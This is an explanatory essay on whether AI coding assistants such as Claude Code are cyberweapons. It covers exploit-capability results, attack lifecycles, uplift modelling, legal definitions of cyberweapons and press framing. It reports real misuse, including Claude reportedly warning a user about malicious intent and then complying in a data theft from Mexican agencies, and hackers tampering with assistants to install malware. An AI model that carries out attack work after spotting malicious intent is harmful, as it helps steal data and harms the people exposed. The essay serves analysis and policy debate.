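# Whether AI coding assistants are cyberweapons: capability, uplift and actual misuse

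## Coding assistants, hacking tools and the steps from capability to harm

An AI coding assistant is a product that writes, edits and often runs software for its user. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. Programmers use them to add features, fix bugs and test the result. Many of the same skills are useful for breaking into other people's computers, and journalists, company executives and officials have begun to describe some of these products, or the AI models inside them, as cyberweapons. Definitions of that word differ over whether design, intent or effect makes software a weapon. What a model can do in a test also differs from what attackers do with it. Much of the evidence on both comes from companies that sell the models or protection against them.

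### From autocomplete to agents

Software that completes a programmer's half-written line is about thirty years old. *Generative AI in Software Development*, a 2026 report from eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs large justice and security databases, traces the later steps: a 2020 system trained on 1.2 billion lines of source code, then assistants that programmers could talk to, and, from early 2025, agents. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps.

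A chatbot without tools only returns text. A programmer can ask it why a program crashes, but then has to paste in the suggested correction, run the program and report what happened. A coding assistant can do these steps itself. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user who wants some failing tests fixed. The assistant runs the tests, reads the error messages, finds and reads the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. If they still fail, it has new error messages to work from.

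Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle from the engineering side. On each pass, the model produces either a final answer or a request for an action, such as running a command. If it requests an action, the software around the model, called scaffolding, carries it out, adds the result to the text so far and queries the model again. One user instruction can lead to hundreds of such requests. The main output is often a change to files on the user's machine, followed by a short message describing it.

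Users decide how much a coding assistant does without their approval. Claude Code has a manual mode that stops for approval before every file edit or command, and an automatic mode in which a separate classifier screens most actions and blocks risky ones. Approval prompts protect users from the assistant's mistakes but do little to stop a user who wants the harmful action, because that user gives the approval. To guard against such users, companies monitor use, ban accounts and train models to refuse plainly malicious requests.

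The loop matters for security because breaking into a system is mostly trial and error. A chatbot can explain a type of attack, but an agent can also try something, see why it failed and try again.

### Finding a flaw to fix it or to use it

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do something a system's owner did not permit. (NIST's *vulnerability* glossary entry, from the US standards agency, lists more than a dozen official definitions, some of which also cover weak procedures and controls.) An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix because the software's maker did not know about it. After the maker publishes a fix, attackers can study the announcement and still use the flaw against anyone who has not installed the fix. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported on Anthropic research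 in which the company's Claude Mythos Preview model turned newly disclosed vulnerabilities into working exploits in hours instead of weeks. If attackers can do the same, users have much less time to install a fix safely.

Defenders and attackers look for flaws in the same way, by reading the code, guessing where it might go wrong and running it to check. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from a developer preparing a fix or from someone planning a break-in. The wording is not enough to tell which. Finding flaws is therefore a dual-use skill, meaning it is useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes.

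After finding a suspected flaw, a defender writes a patch and an attacker writes an exploit. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by an independent research group, points out that a working exploit also helps a defender, because it confirms that the flaw is real. This is useful to maintainers who receive many automated bug reports and need to discard the false ones.

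In the best-documented case, skill at fixing software flaws and skill at exploiting them improved together, but not always at the same rate. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, write that Anthropic did not train the model specifically to attack software. They attribute its ability to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they say improved both its patching and its exploitation. Yet only a month earlier, the company had judged a previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Given vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had since fixed, Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. In a rerun of the experiment, Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Models can therefore be good at fixing flaws but poor at exploiting them until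 a single release changes that. These are Anthropic's figures for its own products, but Epoch AI also found a large jump in exploit development after combining about fifteen benchmarks.

### The stages of an attack

An exploit is usually only one part of an attack. Security specialists divide an intrusion into stages, called the attack lifecycle. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses a seven-stage version devised by the defence company Lockheed Martin. The attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares the malicious code (weaponization), gets it to the victim (delivery) and triggers a vulnerability (exploitation). The attacker then establishes a lasting foothold (installation) and sets up a channel for sending instructions to the compromised machine (command and control), and only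 in the last stage steals, encrypts or destroys anything (actions on objectives).

Coding skill clearly helps in the middle of that sequence. The other stages also require persuasion, patience, knowledge of how an organisation works, and the ability to stay unnoticed. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on Google's records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. These attempts covered every stage of an attack, and many were mundane, such as researching a target or making a fraudulent email more convincing. Rodriguez and colleagues complain that evaluators have concentrated on exploitation and neglected reconnaissance, evasion and persistence.

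### The precedent of penetration-testing software

Defenders have long bought software that behaves like an attacker. In a penetration test, a company hires specialists to break into its systems and report how they did it. Cobalt Strike, a standard product for this work, imitates what an intruder does after getting in. It dates from 2012, and the security firm Fortra bought it in 2020. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) describes it as a legitimate and popular tool whose maker vets customers and binds them to usage restrictions and export controls.

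Criminals still used Cobalt Strike by stealing older versions and removing the licence checks. Microsoft linked ransomware families associated with these cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries. It also saw groups acting for the Russian, Chinese, Vietnamese and Iranian governments use cracked copies. In March 2023 a US court allowed Microsoft, Fortra and a health-sector security group to disrupt the servers involved. The following year the UK's National Crime Agency led an international operation against 690 instances of the illicit software, and 593 were offline within a week. Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reports an 80% fall in unauthorised copies over two years. That is the vendor's own count, and it does not show whether the criminals gave up or moved to another tool.

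Cobalt Strike is much closer to a purpose-built attack tool than any coding assistant is, yet the security industry treats it as a legitimate product that criminals abuse. On this point, the comparison supports sceptics of the weapon label. It is less reassuring about control, because vetting buyers did not keep the software from people who never bought it. A coding assistant that runs on its maker's servers is harder to steal, and the maker can monitor its use and close accounts. But when a developer publishes the trained model itself, known as an open-weight model, anyone can copy and modify it, and no vendor can withdraw it.

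Fuzzers, which feed random input to software until it crashes, are a more encouraging precedent. Security specialists once worried that they would help attackers find flaws faster. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they did, but fuzzing has since become a routine part of defence. They expect language models to eventually become one too, after a period that "may be tumultuous". However, the newer models can also write the exploit, which a fuzzer leaves to a human.

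### The chain from capability to harm

Between a model's test score and a damaged hospital lie several conditions that have to hold. Each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Link | Question | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the model do the task under test conditions? | Benchmarks; capture-the-flag challenges, where success means retrieving hidden text from a vulnerable system; cyber ranges, which are simulated networks |
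| Access | Can an attacker get that capability in spite of the safeguards? | Release terms, identity checks, tests of safeguards, the strength of open-weight models |
| Intent | Does someone with access want to attack? | Threat intelligence, criminal cases, patterns of use |
| Uplift | How much better, faster or more widely can the attacker act than with other available means? | Trials that compare people with and without AI |
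| Attempt | Does anyone use the model against a real target? | Providers' usage records, incident reports |
| Success | Does the attack achieve its aim? | Forensic investigations, victims' accounts |
| Harm | What does it cost, and whom? | Losses, outages, stolen data |

People arguing about this in public tend to jump from the first row to the last. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) rightly says that the risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model, though OpenAI sells the models and has an interest in wide access to them. Of the steps between capability and harm, intent is probably the least restrictive. DFRLab's 2024 brief *AI in Cyber and Software Security* observed that if AI supplies the means, plenty of actors will have the motive. It already treated hackers' use of AI as established, but left open how much that use added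 to the danger.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, put numbers on the later links. They estimate expected yearly damage for a given type of attack from four quantities, which in simplified form multiply together:

expected damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

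AI could raise any of the four quantities. The authors distinguish efficacy uplift (a better chance of success), volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (larger or better-defended victims). They modelled nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage, and found that the AI systems of the time raised the estimated total risk in seven. No single quantity accounted for most of the increase. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, while language models standing in for experts estimated it for the rest, and the authors advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They also assume that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, so the estimates leave out any protection from safeguards.

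Murray and colleagues assume that an attacker must succeed at every step, so the chance of success is itself the product of the chances of the individual steps. In an invented example, an attack on a company has three steps. An employee must open a malicious file (chance 0.5), the exploit must work on the company's software (0.1), and the attacker must copy the data out before anyone notices (0.5). Each figure is the chance that the step succeeds once the earlier ones have.

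- With no help, the attack succeeds 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.5% of the time.
- If an assistant raises the exploit's chance from 0.1 to 0.8, the result is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20%.
- If it instead raises one of the 0.5s to 0.8, the result is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 4%.

Help matters most at an attack's bottleneck, because that step has the most room for improvement. Improving a step that already works half the time can at most double the attack's overall success rate. Rodriguez and colleagues looked for bottlenecks in real attacks by combining records of past breaches with experts' estimates of how much time, effort and knowledge each stage takes. They argue that AI's main danger is that it makes the most demanding stages easier.

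In the same invented example, a model with a high test score could provide a large or small uplift. Even with a flawless exploit, the attack would succeed only 25% of the time, because the other two conditions must still be met. If the attacker could already buy an exploit that works 60% of the time, the attack would succeed 15% of the time without the assistant, and an assistant that raised the exploit's success rate to 80% would add only five percentage points. The same model therefore provides less uplift to an attacker who already has a better exploit. Attackers can also make up for less skill with more attempts, since 800 attempts at 2.5% yield the same twenty expected successes as 100 attempts at 20%. A company that uses its own assistant to find and patch the flaw first pushes the exploit's chance of working towards zero.

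In real attacks, steps can partly succeed, and an attacker who fails at one may find a way round it. Murray and colleagues call their all-or-nothing assumption a first-order approximation.

Calling a coding assistant a cyberweapon therefore raises two questions. The first is whether the tool is a weapon, which depends on how weapons are defined. The second is how far its measured capability predicts misuse, which depends on the other steps between capability and harm. Answering one does not settle the other, because a general-purpose product could fail every definition of a weapon and still increase the number of successful attacks.

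## What makes software a cyberweapon under academic and legal definitions

Governments have not agreed on a binding international definition of a cyberweapon, and even the term is controversial because it has legal implications (Reinhold and Reuter, 2021). Scholars and military lawyers have written definitions for different purposes, such as explaining how states fight or deciding which tools need legal review before an army may use them. Most of these definitions predate AI agents, and a coding assistant can meet one and not another.

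### Four definitions

In an often-quoted definition, *Cyber-Weapons* (Rid and McBurney, 2012) describes a cyberweapon as computer code that someone uses, or designs for use, in order to harm living things, systems or structures, or to threaten them with harm. The harm can be physical or mental, or it can be a loss of function. Code that an attacker holds back as a threat also counts. Because the definition requires intent, it excludes the faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike that accidentally crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024. An essay in E-International Relations that adopts the definition interprets it as also excluding low-level viruses and economic espionage.

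Rid and McBurney place attack code on a spectrum from generic tools with little destructive potential to specific tools with a great deal. They argue that a more destructive cyberweapon takes more resources, intelligence and time to build and probably works against fewer targets. The Register (2012), reporting on their paper, gave the example of Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme but spread to more than 100,000 Windows computers without damaging them. An ordinary coding assistant has no specific target, so it would sit at the generic, least destructive end of the spectrum, if anywhere, although it might help someone build a tool at the destructive end.

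The political scientist Trey Herr starts instead from how malware is built. In *Cyber Weapons and Export Control*, Herr and Rosenzweig (2015) use his framework to divide malware into three components. A propagation method carries the code to its target, for example by email or on a USB stick. One or more exploits use flaws to run the code there. The payload does what the attacker wanted, such as deleting data or interfering with industrial machinery. A cyberweapon needs all three, and its payload must be able to cause destructive digital or physical effects. CSPRI's *PrEP*, a summary of the framework from a George Washington University institute, lists stealing password files as something a payload might do. A spying program can therefore have all three components without being a cyberweapon.

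Herr and Rosenzweig treat exploits as inherently dual-use. Programmers write an exploit to fit a flaw and a payload to produce an effect, so one exploit can be used with many payloads. Much of the public alarm about AI concerns models' skill at finding flaws and writing exploits, but for Herr and Rosenzweig the exploit is not the component that makes malware a weapon.

The US military often uses the vaguer term "capability". Kallberg (2018), in *The Second Amendment and Cyber Weapons*, found that the Department of Defense had no uniform definition of cyber arms and referred instead to a capability, meaning a device, program or technique "designed to create an effect in or through cyberspace". This definition doesn't require harm or an enemy, so read literally it covers a web browser, and certainly a coding assistant that edits files and runs commands. It describes what a commander might use,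 but it doesn't distinguish weapons from other tools.

Kallberg also quotes a definition from the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training centre in Estonia. It covers hardware or software "designed or applied to cause damage through the cyber domain". This definition makes damage essential, but because of the words "or applied", it includes any program that somebody has used to cause damage.

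### Design, intent, use and effect

These definitions draw on four tests: what a tool's makers built it to do (design), what the person holding it wants (intent), what someone has done with it (use), and what harm it causes or could cause (effect). Definitions differ in which tests they apply and how they combine them. Herr and Rosenzweig require a design for destructive effects. The NATO centre accepts either design or use, as long as the effect is damage. Rid and McBurney also accept either, but they require an aim as well. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* defines cyberweapons as applications that someone both designed and intended to have specific negative effects on a target's systems or information.

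The use test sets no limit on what counts as a weapon, though it has some appeal because a person hit with a hammer has little reason to care what the hammer was for. *Easier Said Than Done* (Brown and Metcalf, 2014), by two military lawyers who had advised US cyber forces, illustrates the problem with the folding shovel that armies issue to infantry. The shovel is metal, pointed and serrated, and soldiers learn to fight with it. Private First Class Anthony Kaho'ohanohano killed two Chinese soldiers with one in Korea in 1951, after running out of ammunition. The military still buys these shovels without a weapons review because it buys them for digging.

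Computers make the problem worse, because an attacker may need no special tool. In 2008 a young man got into Sarah Palin's email by guessing the answers to her password-reset questions. Brown and Metcalf ask of this case, "where is the weapon?" In 2000 a man in Maroochy Shire, Australia, flooded a creek with raw sewage after the local authority had turned him down for a job. He used login details he had kept from his job at the company that installed the system. If use alone makes something a weapon, the weapons in these cases were a password-reset page and a sewage plant's own control software.

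Kallberg raises a constitutional objection to the NATO centre's words "or applied". He argues that letting later use turn a non-weapon into a weapon changes its legal status after the fact, and that the US Constitution forbids retroactive laws. This goes too far as an objection to punishing attackers, because American courts often treat a car or a bottle as a deadly weapon when someone attacks with it, and the attacker knows at the time what he is doing. The objection is stronger against a ban on owning or selling a tool, because an owner cannot know what somebody else will later do with another copy.

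Herr and Rosenzweig object on more practical grounds that a definition based on use cannot guide decisions about making, selling or stockpiling a tool, because those decisions come before anyone uses it. If one customer breaks into a bank with a coding assistant, the use test makes the product a weapon only in that customer's hands. That may help a prosecutor, but it does little to help the company and its regulator decide whether the product should be sold.

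Classifying software by its design gives more consistent answers but can overlook what the software is able to do. Network scanners and Cobalt Strike are useful to both defenders and attackers. Kallberg notes that a scanner can help someone install a printer or help an intruder study a network. An AI model's developers may not have designed the relevant ability. Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview specifically to attack software, so under a test based only on design, the model would not be a weapon however well it exploited flaws.

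### How much harm counts

Lawyers who specialise in armed conflict set a high bar for harm. Boothby (2013), in *Methods and Means of Cyber Warfare*, counts computer equipment as a cyberweapon only if it is designed, intended or used to kill or injure people or to damage or destroy objects. He distinguishes three orders of effect. An attack on a waterworks first changes data in the control computer, then interrupts the service it controls, and finally affects the people who depend on the water. Harm at any of these levels can make the tool a weapon. Harm to data counts only if the system needs the data to operate, and a stoppage counts as damage if production cannot resume without repairs. Temporary inconvenience and spying do not count.

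The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a non-binding restatement of international law on cyber operations by a group of experts, takes a similar approach. CCDCOE's *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare* quotes its commentary, which defines cyberweapons as cyber means of warfare "used, designed, or intended to be used to cause" injury, death, damage or destruction. According to *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), from West Point's Lieber Institute, most of the experts would also count a computer that stops working without visible damage as damaged if repairing it means replacing physical components.

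These thresholds lead to different answers for ordinary crimes. Suppose ransomware locks a hospital's files until staff restore them from backups. Rid and McBurney's definition covers this, because functional harm is enough. Most of the Tallinn experts would not count it as damage, since nobody has to replace hardware, though the answer would change if the attacker could expect patients to die. A thief who copies the hospital's records and leaves everything running has damaged nothing under either definition. Much of cybercrime is fraud and data theft, so an AI system could make cybercrime considerably worse without anybody using a cyberweapon in the legal sense.

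Outsiders also find it hard to tell spying from preparation for damage. Brown and Metcalf observe that both often begin with the same techniques, and that an intruder who controls a computer can copy its contents or wreck it. A victim who discovers the intrusion before any damage is done cannot tell which was coming, so any judgement about its effect is largely a guess about the intruder's intent.

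### Weapons reviews under the law of armed conflict

Military lawyers need to decide whether software counts as a weapon before it does any damage. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Means are roughly the equipment, and methods are the ways of fighting with it. A review might find that a weapon is unlawful because nobody can aim it at a military target or control its effects.

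The United States is not a party to the protocol, but its Department of Defense has required legal reviews of weapons since 1974. *Classification of Cyber Capabilities and Operations as Weapons, Means, or Methods* (Biller and Schmitt, 2019) describes a prevailing view that customary law, which can bind states without a treaty, also requires militaries to review at least the means of warfare before fielding them.

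Australia said in a 2020 position, reproduced by the CCDCOE, that a cyber capability could need an Article 36 weapons review "in certain circumstances". Austria took a broader position in 2024, quoted in the CCDCOE's *Means and methods of cyber warfare*, counting any software used, designed or intended for an attack by cyber means as a means of warfare.

*Cyber Operations* (2015), a chapter of the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, says the department's policy is to review weapons that employ cyber capabilities, but cautions that not all cyber capabilities are weapons. Its example of a prohibited weapon is a destructive virus that spreads uncontrollably through civilian internet systems. Biller and Schmitt infer that the department regards only destructive capabilities as weapons, but complain that the manual does not explain what kind of destruction it means. The US Air Force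 reviews both weapons and relevant cyber capabilities, yet its 2018 instruction classifies cyber capabilities as neither weapons nor non-lethal weapons.

Biller and Schmitt argue that code is never a weapon or a means of warfare, although a cyber operation can sometimes be a method of warfare. They compared how undisputed weapons do damage and concluded that cyber capabilities lack a key feature these weapons share. Schmitt had edited the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, whose experts all regarded malware as a weapon. Leading specialists therefore disagree about even the clearest cases, such as malware.

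The label has consequences beyond the review. For example, a country at war may not move munitions across neutral territory, and most of the Tallinn experts would apply this rule to cyberweapons that pass through a neutral country's networks. Brown and Metcalf worry about the volume of legal work. Programmers may alter a cyber tool many times a day, and if every tool were a weapon and every edit needed a review, the military would need "a legion of operations attorneys". Brown and Metcalf would therefore count as weapons only objects whose primary purpose is to kill, injure, damage or destroy. Under this definition, a state could cause serious physical harm by cyber means without using a weapon. They accept this odd result because lawyers would still review the operation itself.

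Coding assistants are civilian products, but an army that buys one may still need to conduct a legal review. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) calls for a review when a state acquires civilian software for use in conflict, if the software is capable of harm and destruction. It excludes tools that the state intends to use below the threshold of armed conflict. The buyer must meet its own duty even if the seller's government has already done a review. An army that bought a coding assistant to write and launch destructive attacks would therefore need a review, although its lawyers might sensibly examine the whole attack system instead of the assistant alone. Buying the same assistant to maintain payroll software would presumably not require one.

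Updates further complicate legal review. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* calls for a new review after significant changes to a cyber tool, but not after minor changes that leave its operational effects the same. The vendor of a coding assistant can replace the underlying model while the product looks the same to its users. A legal review of an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 would have revealed little about the exploits that Mythos Preview could write.

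### Criminal law on hacking tools

Most attackers are not fighting a war, so they fall under criminal law rather than the law of armed conflict. A court can convict them without deciding whether their tools are weapons. In most countries, breaking into a computer without permission is an offence, whatever the tool. Separate offences cover making, selling or obtaining hacking tools before an attack, and these laws have to deal directly with dual-use tools.

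Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, covers a program only if it was designed or adapted primarily for offences such as illegal access or data interference, and the accused intends it to be used for such an offence. The article exempts tools for authorised testing or protection of computer systems. According to the treaty's explanatory report, the drafters considered covering only tools made exclusively for crime, but feared that prosecutors could rarely prove that a tool had no other purpose. They also decided against covering every tool and relying on intent alone. They chose "primarily" as a compromise and expected it to exclude dual-use tools in most cases.

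Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to any "article", including a program or data in electronic form, whatever it was designed for. It is an offence to make, adapt or supply one intending it to be used for a computer misuse offence, or to obtain one in order to commit such an offence. A supplier who doesn't intend any crime can still be guilty if he believes the article is likely to help someone commit one. This standard is difficult for people who publish security tools and know that criminals download them. The Crown Prosecution Service therefore directs prosecutors to consider, among other things, whether a tool is widely used for legitimate purposes and is sold through legitimate channels.

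A company that sells a coding assistant to millions of programmers knows that a few will misuse it, but it probably doesn't believe that any given customer is likely to. A customer who signs up in order to break into a computer has the intent that section 3A requires. The wording is less clear on whether access to a model on someone else's server counts as obtaining an "article".

Section 202c of the German Criminal Code, which dates from 2007, punishes people who prepare data espionage or interception by producing, obtaining or distributing programs whose purpose is to commit such an offence. Security specialists feared it would criminalise their ordinary tools, and some complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. In 2009 the court declined to take up the complaints because it did not think the provision threatened the complainants' work. It held that the provision covers a program only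 if the developer wrote or modified it with a criminal purpose and this purpose shows outwardly. Being suitable for crime is not enough. Someone who obtains real malware to test a client's systems with permission also lacks the intent to prepare a crime.

Under the convention and the German provision, the tool itself must have a criminal purpose, so a bad intention does not make an ordinary tool criminal. In the UK, however, intention can make it an offence to obtain almost any program. None of these laws would make it illegal to sell an ordinary coding assistant.

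### Skill and capability as the weapon

Researchers at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory write in *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) that in cyber warfare "skill is the weapon", rather than the tool. They reason that a cyberweapon stops working once victims learn of the attack and fix the flaw, so an attacker's lasting strength is the ability to make the next one. As defences improve, only states and organisations with similar resources can maintain that ability. The researchers worry that AI agents could make it widely available.

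This is a persuasive account of where power comes from. It also fits the Palin and Maroochy cases, in which the attackers relied on knowledge and used no special tool. If agents make expertise easier to obtain, they also weaken the link Rid and McBurney drew between destructive potential and cost, although an attacker would still need intelligence about the particular target.

However, this definition is as unlimited as the use test. It would cover the attack skills that security engineers have and universities teach, and a government that treated this knowledge as a weapon would also severely weaken defence. But AI puts skill that only people once had into a product. A company can run thousands of copies of a model, which is impossible with a human expert, and it can test each version before release. This makes a model's skill easier to regulate than a person's, whether or not anyone calls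 it a weapon.

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) try to include capability in a legal definition of AI weaponization. They object to the US practice of judging an AI model's danger by the computing power used to train it, such as the threshold of 10²⁶ operations set by a 2023 executive order. They argue that small, specialised systems can be dangerous even far below such thresholds, and cite Ukraine's military use of models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. They instead define AI weaponization as the "intentional employment or objective immediate capability" of an AI system to produce certain effects.

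Each part of the definition does separate work:

- **Intentional employment** covers people who deliberately misuse a system, and leaves out those who study it for legitimate reasons.
- **Objective immediate capability** covers the system itself, whatever its developer intended. One of the authors' examples is a system that can generate zero-day exploits.
- **Harm** may be physical, digital or psychological. Digital harm includes destroying data and disabling infrastructure.
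- **Asymmetric advantage in conflict** covers systems that let a smaller force neutralise a larger one, even by non-lethal means.
- **Material facilitation** covers systems that reduce the skill, time or resources that an attacker needs. The harm must be immediate or achievable with low-resource modifications, so a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to find military targets does not qualify.

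The main advantage of this proposal is that a regulator can apply it before anyone attacks. It also avoids the weakness of the design test, because a model's abilities count even if nobody planned them. But although the paper calls it an "intent-and-capability" definition, the two criteria are joined by "or", so a model can qualify on capability alone. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own account of the law of armed conflict, in which a model becomes a weapon through intentional development, modification or deployment.

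The definition also covers defenders' tools. The authors' examples of material facilitation include models that autonomously discover software vulnerabilities, which is what a maintainer wants from a coding assistant. A model like Claude Mythos Preview would qualify even if every customer used it only to fix their own software. The definition can exclude a large model with benign uses if it has no credible misuse scenarios, but a strong coding model always has credible misuse scenarios.

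The cyber benchmarks that Gupta and Reddie propose would record how quickly a system finds flaws in a sandbox and how often its exploits work. These results would measure capability but not uplift, meaning whether the system saves an attacker skill or time. Their definition is therefore more convincing as a reason to examine a model closely than as proof that it is a weapon.

### One assistant in three settings

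Three cases show how far the tests diverge. The first is an ordinary coding assistant, as its maker sells it. The second is the same assistant after an attacker has put it inside attack scaffolding, software that supplies it with targets, hacking tools and a sequence of tasks, as has happened in real intrusions. The third is finished malware that spreads through a waterworks' network and ruins its control equipment. For the Tallinn test, we assume an armed conflict.

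| Test | Assistant as sold | Assistant inside attack scaffolding | Finished destructive malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use or design, with the aim of harm | No | Yes for disruption, no for spying alone | Yes |
| Three components with a destructive payload | No | Only once it has produced all three | Yes |
| US military "cyber capability" | Yes, read literally | Yes | Yes |
| NATO centre: designed or applied to cause damage | No | Yes, if the attacker causes damage | Yes |
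| *Tallinn Manual 2.0* | No | Only if the attacker seeks or causes injury or damage | Yes |
| Primary purpose of injury or damage | No | Not the assistant, possibly the whole system | Yes |
| Code is never a weapon | No | No | No |
| Intentional employment or immediate capability | Depends on its abilities | Yes | Yes |
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 (criminal tool) | No | The scaffolding, if someone built it for crime | Yes, given criminal intent |

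The middle column is difficult because a test could apply to the assistant, to the scaffolding or to both together. CCDCOE's *Scenario 22* offers one way to decide. It describes a weapon as "that aspect of the system used to cause damage or destruction". Under that description, an assistant that only researches targets or sorts stolen files is not the weapon, but one that writes and runs the commands that destroy a victim's data is much harder to exclude. The company sells the same product in both cases, and the attacker supplies the purpose and the scaffolding, so the word "weapon", if it fits at all, fits the assembled system better than the assistant.

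The law of armed conflict also classifies the person who runs such a system, and the system's degree of autonomy may matter more to that classification than whether it is labelled a cyberweapon. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Tan, 2026) applies this rule to three cases. In one, a volunteer has a language model draft an attack script, edits it and launches the attack. In another, an agent proposes each step and a volunteer approves it. Both volunteers take a direct part, because a human performs the act that causes the harm.

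The hard case is a volunteer who gives a group of AI agents a broad goal, starts them and leaves them to run. The agents then make decisions the volunteer never made, so the volunteer's act no longer causes the harm in a single step, which the usual test requires. By default, the law would treat the volunteer like a weapons manufacturer or a researcher, who contributes only indirectly. Saito and colleagues think this treatment defeats the purpose of the rule.

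Others may find the case less novel. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) reports that experts at a November 2025 workshop likened someone who has stopped controlling an AI-enabled cyber tool to a civilian who has finished planting an improvised bomb. A person who plants a bomb participates directly in hostilities even if it explodes much later. Saito and colleagues argue that the comparison fails because whoever sets a mine or booby trap has already built the decisive choices into the device, while the agents make theirs after the volunteer has gone.

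## How journalists, companies and officials use the weapon label

People who publicly call an AI model a weapon rarely apply any of these legal or academic tests. Their statements show how people classify AI products, not what the products can do.

The Atlantic Council's *Hacking with AI* (2024), a report from a US think tank, considered different phases of an attack and different types of attacker separately when it examined whether generative AI could help hackers. The "weapon" label leaves out these distinctions, which matter because evidence that a model helps an amateur write a fraudulent email has little bearing on whether it helps a spy agency stay hidden.

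Since 2025, public statements have described AI models in roughly four ways, and each suggests a different culprit and a different remedy.

| Description | Who seems responsible | What seems to follow |
|---|---|---|
| The model is a weapon | The company that made it | Control of the product |
| Someone weaponized the model | The attacker | Pursuit of the user |
| The model is dual-use | The attacker, and owners of insecure systems | Repair of the target, often with wider access for defenders |
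| The model is a strategic asset | Governments | Keeping it from rivals, or building an equivalent |

### The model as a weapon

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about forty organisations through Project Glasswing, so they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. Fast Company Middle East's *Did Anthropic just soft-launch the scariest AI model yet?* described a model that could, "in the wrong hands", be a "super-dangerous cyberweapon". If the model is dangerous only in the wrong hands, the obvious remedy is to control who gets it, which at first only Anthropic can do.

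SpaceWar's *The Day the Locks Broke* interpreted the limited release as an admission by Anthropic that "a weapon of this calibre" could not circulate openly. Anthropic's stated reason was the risk of misuse, since hackers could use the model to exploit security holes very quickly.

Bloomberg Government's editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (24 April 2026) instead called the model "a world-class hacker", which casts it as the attacker rather than a weapon an attacker might use. The editorial nevertheless praised Anthropic for withholding the model and working with other companies on repairs.

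A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising how powerful it is. A columnist asked in The Observer's *Anthropic's Mythos AI heralds a new era of cybersecurity* (2026) whether Anthropic was inflating the hype or acting responsibly, and concluded that it was "probably a bit of both". He recalled that OpenAI had made a similar show of caution over GPT-2, a much earlier language model.

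### "Weaponized" coding assistants

Headlines about Claude Code tend to use the verb "weaponize" rather than the noun "weapon". Anthropic had already used the verb in August 2025, when it announced that "Agentic AI has been weaponized" (Anthropic, 2025). It meant that criminals were now using models to carry out attacks as well as to get advice. One of its examples was a large extortion operation that used Claude Code.

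In early March 2026 the security press covered a data theft from Mexican government agencies in which the attacker had used Claude Code. Two headlines used the verb "weaponize": Apostol's (2026) *Claude Code Weaponized in Mexican Government Cyberattack, Exposing Roughly 195 Million Identities* and SecurityWeek's *Hackers Weaponize Claude Code in Mexican Government Cyberattack*. Officials used it too. *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, warned of generative AI "being weaponized".

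Others chose milder words for the same theft. Paganini (2026), in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, put "abused" in the headline, although his text said that generative AI "can be weaponized". Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* has only "used". Paganini, ThaiCERT and Schneier on Security relied on research by one Israeli startup, Gambit Security, so the stronger word reflects an editor's choice rather than a worse attack.

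Saying that an attacker "weaponized" Claude Code implies that the product was not a weapon as sold, and it puts the blame on the attacker. Anthropic's response in the Mexican case fits this view, since it banned the accounts involved. But according to a report that Schneier on Security quotes, Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent and then complied, so a reader might reasonably blame the maker's safeguards as well.

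The verb also covers attacks on an assistant's legitimate users. Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* reports that Google used the term weaponization for an operation in which hackers tampered with Claude Code inside cryptocurrency companies so that it installed malware. Banning those users' accounts would have punished the victims.

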